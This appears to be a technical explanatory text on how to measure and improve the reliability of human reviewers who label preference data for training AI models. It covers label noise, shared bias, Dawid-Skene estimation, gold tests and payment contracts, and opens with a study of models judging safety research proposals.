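Some judgements can't be checked by running a test or looking up a source. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, such as a plan for detecting when a model is deceptive. A model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

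Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Among the revised judgements they felt strongly about, the estimate was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final test, the team kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%, higher than experts would reach on ordinary proposals.

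The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so even its lead over guessing is uncertain. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. With so few pairs, the test can't reliably rank the models.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Better instructions might correct this bias.

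In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither side had enough time. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores and change the researchers' choices. For now, a developer who needs such judgements has little reason to let a model make them alone. A single expert's quick verdict isn't a safe substitute either, because the researchers agreed so little before discussion.

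## Mathematical models of reviewers and their incentives

Measurements of agreement and error describe particular projects. Mathematical models can show how a given kind of error affects training data in general, how many test items a project needs to catch it, and how reviewers might respond to a payment rule. These results depend on assumptions about reviewers that are often false in real projects.

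### Random errors shrink preferences

Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer one completion to another, but reviewers randomly record the wrong choice on a fifth of comparisons. The preferred completion wins if a reviewer prefers it and records that correctly ($0.9 \times 0.8$), or prefers the other one and records that wrongly ($0.1 \times 0.2$). It therefore appears to have the support of 74%. If $p$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ the share of flipped labels, the observed share is

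$$q = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which falls from 2.20 to 1.05 when $q$ replaces $p$. The scores keep the same order as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, because $q$ then stays on the same side of one half as $p$.

A reviewer who guesses on 40% of comparisons flips a fifth of the labels, since half the guesses are right by luck. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several preference datasets with more than 20% noise, so this isn't an extreme case. A project can compensate by collecting more labels. When two responses are almost equally preferred, it needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels to measure the preference equally well if 20% are flipped, and 25 times as many if 40% are flipped.

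Flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones, which can change the order of completions that nobody compared directly. Suppose 99% of people prefer A to C, 90% prefer B to D, and 90% prefer D to C. In log-odds, A is 4.60 above C and B is 4.39 above C (two steps of about 2.20), so A is slightly better than B. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, these gaps fall to 1.35 for A and 2.09 for B. A reward model that fitted the flipped comparisons exactly would rank B above A.

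A team that knows $\varepsilon$ can correct for this effect by solving the formula for $p$. To estimate $\varepsilon$, the team has to measure how reliable its reviewers are.

### More labels only confirm a shared bias

Collecting more labels averages out reviewers' random errors, but not the errors they share. If most careful readers would prefer the shorter of two completions, but a liking for length leads 70% of reviewers to choose the longer one, ten thousand labels will give a very precise estimate of that 70%, and most of them will still favor the longer completion.

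Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a project that keeps asking more people or AI judges whether an existing label is right. In their model, each of them supports a right label with probability $\sigma(w+\Delta)$ and a wrong one with probability $\sigma(-w+\Delta)$, where $w$ measures how well they judge and $\Delta$ measures how far a shared bias pushes them towards the label.

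If $w$ is 1 and there is no bias, judges support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27%. Suppose instead that the label wrongly favours the longer completion and the judges' shared preference for length makes $\Delta$ equal to 2. They support this wrong label 73% of the time, as often as unbiased judges support a right one, so repeating the check won't distinguish the two cases.

A project that ignored the bias would, on average, become more confident in a wrong label with each check. It would add 1 to the log-odds that the label is right for each vote in favour and subtract 1 for each vote against. Starting from even odds, 20 checks of a wrong label would bring the log-odds to about 9.2 on average, or 99.99% confidence that the label is right.

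The solution is to keep both explanations open and look for evidence less affected by the bias, such as a new label from another source. An editor could also shorten the longer completion without removing anything important. If that removed the bias, support for the wrong label would drop to 27%.

In simulations where shared bias made repeat checks unreliable, Yang and colleagues reduced the combined cost of checking and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. The calculation assumes $w$ and $\Delta$ are known, so a real project would first have to measure how much length influences its reviewers.

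Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine AI judges overlapped. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine were worth 2.18 votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.6.

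Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is about as informative as four to six independent votes. The estimate treats the majority label from 100 people as correct, so it misses errors that most of them make. It also draws each panel's labels at random from everyone who labelled the item, whereas a project's reviewers may share training and habits.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

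When several reviewers label the same items, a project can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed the classic method in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It alternates between two steps, for which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas:

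1. Use the current estimates of reliability to calculate how probable each answer is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how reliable each reviewer is.

The full method estimates how often each reviewer gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct, so it can distinguish a reviewer who rejects too many good completions from one who approves too many bad ones. A simpler version uses a single accuracy for each reviewer.

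Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label many of the same pairs and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The project sees only that Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. Let $s = 2a-1$, where $a$ is a reviewer's accuracy, so that $s$ is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two reviewers, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their values of $s$. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so

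$$s_{\text{Ana}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8,$$

which gives an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives Ben 80% and Cara 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the project also has to assume that its reviewers do better than guessing.

Comparing each person with the majority vote would be less accurate. It would give Ana 88%, Ben 86% and Cara 70%, and would overstate Cara's accuracy because her own vote helps form the majority. The two-step method can start from these figures and, with enough items, reach the correct ones.

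The estimates of reviewers' accuracy can overturn a majority vote. If Ben and Cara disagree with Ana, Ana's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her answer. Ben's accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1 against it and Cara's gives 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 6 in favour of Ana's answer, so it has a 60% probability of being right even though she is outvoted.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two assumptions behind the method, that each reviewer behaves the same way throughout and that reviewers' errors are independent given the right answer. If the errors are not independent, the method can rank less accurate reviewers above more accurate ones. Suppose Ana is right 80% of the time, while Ben and Cara always choose the longer completion, which is right 70% of the time. If Ana's errors are unrelated to length, she agrees with each of them on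 62% of pairs, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on every pair. The formula then gives Ben and Cara an accuracy of 100% and Ana 62%.

Kohli's AI judges show a milder form of this problem. On one dataset, the Dawid-Skene method chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another, it did slightly better, with 89.5% against 88.7%.

*CARE* (2026) describes a method that accounts for hidden factors that affect all the judges, such as verbosity. A project using it still needs a reason to believe that one common factor is quality and another is a preference for length. Gold items on which the shorter completion is better could provide that reason.

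These methods also need several reviewers to label the same items. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison, so only its pool of shared items could have been used to model its reviewers.

### What a short gold test can detect

Gold items avoid the problem of shared errors if someone outside the group has established the answers. How well they work depends on their number. With ten two-way items and a pass mark of eight, a reviewer with accuracy $a$ passes with probability

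$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}a^k(1-a)^{10-k}.$$

For a careful reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the terms for eight, nine and ten right answers are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, or 93% in total. The other reviewers in this table are also right 90% of the time when they pay attention, but guess on some items:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 86 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
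| Always careful | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Guesses on a fifth of items | 82% | 74% | 18% |
| Guesses on half | 70% | 38% | Under 0.1% |
| Guesses on all | 50% | 5% | Almost never |

The short test removes reviewers who guess on everything but barely reduces the share who are mildly careless. If 60 of 100 reviewers are careful, 30 guess on a fifth of items and 10 guess on everything, about 78 will pass. The mildly careless will make up 28% of those who pass, down from 30% before the test.

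The longer test catches most of these people, but slowly. If 5% of tasks are gold items, a reviewer has to complete 2,000 tasks to answer 100 gold items. A project could use the first ten gold items to remove guessers and keep a running score to find milder problems.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items that have clear answers and look like the ordinary work. They find candidates by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and experts can then check these pairs. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

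They tested such items on Prolific and compared them with attention checks. The results cover 90 annotators. Annotators who answered every test item correctly also did better on the other items than those who missed at least one, and this difference was larger when the test used real gold items.

However, the two requirements conflict because pairs with a clear answer are easier than typical pairs. A reviewer who skims may therefore pass the test and still judge the other pairs poorly. A reward model that favours length may also select gold items on which the longer completion wins, and the test would then reward reviewers for the same bias.

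### Checking against experts or repeated items

Preference questions often have no answer that everyone accepts, so gold items are hard to write. The main alternatives are to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, or to show the reviewer some pairs twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares the two with a simple model of effort. On each pair, the reviewer is careful with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful reviewer chooses the first completion with probability $p$, the share of the population that prefers it.

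If an expert chooses it with probability $p_e$, the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right),$$

where a project would use the average of $c$ over the pairs it checks. For repeated pairs, the reviewer gives the same answer with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds.

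The next table compares a reviewer who is always careful with one who guesses on a fifth of pairs. It assumes that experts' preferences split the same way as the population's and that $\delta$ is 0.1. The last column gives roughly how many checks a project needs to tell the two apart, with a 10% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
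|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | 270 |
| Expert, pairs that split 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% | 100,000 |
| Repeated pairs | 95% | 86% | 65 |

When two outputs are of similar quality, even careful reviewers agree on which is better only slightly more often than chance, so disagreeing with an expert is almost no evidence of low effort. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test of effort would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per reviewer on three of four real datasets. They point out that a company that could pay for that much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

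Experts have the advantage on factual tasks. When careful people nearly all choose the same answer, $c$ is close to 1 and can exceed $1-\delta$. An expert can also recognise a confident mistake that the reviewer would repeat.

Showing a reviewer the same pair more than once measures consistency, not accuracy. A reviewer who always chooses the longer completion gives the same answer every time, as does one who always clicks the left-hand completion, unless the project swaps the order. Reviewers may also repeat their first answer because they remember it.

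The results don't separate $\eta$ from $\delta$ either. If $\delta$ is 0.1, an agreement rate of 86% fits a reviewer who guesses on a fifth of pairs, but if $\delta$ is 0.28, it fits one who is always careful. A project therefore has to measure how often people it trusts contradict themselves. The 15 to 20 repeats per person that Ghafouri and colleagues suggested would be too few to detect mild carelessness in this example.

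### Paying for measured quality

Liu and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the checks. The reviewer knows the payment rule and chooses the effort $\eta$ that best balances expected pay against the burden of working carefully. The company sees only the results of $n$ checks. Its benchmark is the profit it could make if it saw $\eta$ directly.

Under a bonus contract, the reviewer receives base pay plus a fixed bonus for passing enough checks. Under a linear contract, pay rises with the share of checks passed. For large $n$, the company's loss compared with the benchmark shrinks in proportion to

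$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \ \text{ for the bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \ \text{ for linear pay}, \qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta_*^2}.$$

$I$ measures how much one check reveals about effort, and $\eta_*$ is the effort level in the benchmark. For repeated pairs, $c = 1-\delta$. No payment rule can make the loss shrink faster than $1/(In)$.

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 cuts the loss to a quarter of its original size with linear pay, but only to about 42% with a bonus. A bonus could still be better when there are few checks, because these figures show only how fast the loss shrinks.

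A bonus works less well than linear pay because it mainly rewards improvement near the pass mark. Suppose the bonus requires 90 matching answers out of 100 repeats. A reviewer who matches 95% of the time already has a 98.9% chance of getting it, so improving to 98% adds only about one percentage point. The reviewer can save effort by staying just far enough above the mark to be safe, whereas linear pay rewards every improvement. The golden-questions paper similarly concludes, for a broader class of tests, that effort under a fixed rule moves towards the pass mark as the number of gold items grows.

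The result assumes that reviewers dislike uncertain pay, that each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the last, that effort can take any value, and that the checks are independent. It also assumes the company knows enough about reviewers' costs and attitudes toward risk to predict how they will respond.

Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If reviewers cared only about their average pay, the right linear contract would eliminate the loss, however few checks there were. If reviewers could choose only among a few effort levels, the result of paying a bonus would approach the best possible with those levels exponentially fast as the number of checks grew, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023.

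Liu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated reviewers, so we don't know whether real reviewers would respond this way. Paying for self-consistency could also backfire, because a reviewer who always chooses the longer completion gets a perfect consistency score with little effort. Adding gold items where the longer completion is the wrong choice would make the scheme safer.

### Judging users by which model they choose

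Chatbot users who pick between two replies never agreed to take tests, and a company can't easily make them judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating their care from the choices themselves. Two language models of different quality write the replies. If careful people prefer the stronger one's reply with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

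$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

This is the label-flip formula with $\eta$ in place of $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is 0.9, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model about 45 times in 50, someone who guesses half the time about 35 times, and a pure guesser about 25. If $\mu$ is 0.6, the expected counts are 30, 27.5 and 25, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance variation.

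The choices alone don't determine $\mu$ and $\eta$ separately. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta = 1$) with $\mu = 0.6$, or have $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li mostly assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate it. A small error in $\mu$ shouldn't change the ranking of users much, as long as $\mu$ is the same for all of them. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then calculates each user's likely level and drops the least attentive users.

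To test it, the researchers simulated 400 users. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin tosses made the others. The researchers then trained a language model with DPO on the choices of all users, of the top 80% by estimated attentiveness, or of users selected by their true attentiveness. The last three columns show how often the trained model beat its starting version:

| Models that wrote the replies | $\mu$ | All users | Estimated top 80% | Selected by true attentiveness |
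|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the two models differed in quality. It may have worked here, unlike in OpenAI's 2020 project, because some simulated users often guessed, whereas OpenAI had already trained its labelers and dismissed the worst. The same reward model was used to simulate the attentive users and to judge which model won, so the results show how well training recovered that reward model's preferences, not people's.

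Real users would be harder to classify. If the stronger model writes longer or more flattering replies, a user who always picks those will look attentive. Careful users will look careless if they prefer the weaker model's brief style or ask about subjects on which the two models are equally good. Dropping such users could remove whole subjects from the data. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by subject and estimating $\mu$ for each group, which would help with differences in subject but not in taste.

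### When the assumptions fail

| Assumption | What fails without it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One true answer | Dawid-Skene accuracies | The label-flip formula and checks with repeated pairs |
| Independent errors | Majority votes and Dawid-Skene | Gold items with answers from outside the group |
| Stable effort | One score as a guide to all of a person's labels | The order within a pair, if fewer than half its labels are flipped |
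| Reviewers who know the rules | Predictions about payment | Estimates of how reliable the work was |

The label-flip formula doesn't need a true answer, because $p$ can be the share of people who prefer a completion. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that each item has a true answer, so it can rate careful reviewers as inaccurate when their values differ from the majority's. Suppose 70% of reviewers want blunt advice and 30% want tactful advice, and the two groups disagree on half of the items, while everyone agrees on the rest. The method will treat the majority's answers as correct and give each reviewer in the minority an accuracy of 50%, so their votes get no weight even though they answered every item carefully.

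Effort also changes during the day. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time for three hours and guesses for the fourth has an average accuracy of 80%. Discounting all the reviewer's labels equally would undervalue three-quarters of them and overvalue the rest. Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness vary with the prompt and the replies, since people may read long replies less carefully. For hired reviewers, a project could also compare gold scores by time of day and length of task. If reviewers guess more on long tasks, the reward model will learn smaller score gaps on those tasks, even where careful people's preferences are as strong as on short ones.

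The payment results are the furthest from current practice. Most data workers in the 2025 survey found their vendors' standards unclear, and people can't aim for a standard they don't know. When reviewers know the standard, a rule that removes anyone below it works much like a bonus contract, with continued work as the bonus. The theory predicts that they will aim to stay just above the standard. A vendor could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its reviewers the standard and comparing the two groups' work on gold items.
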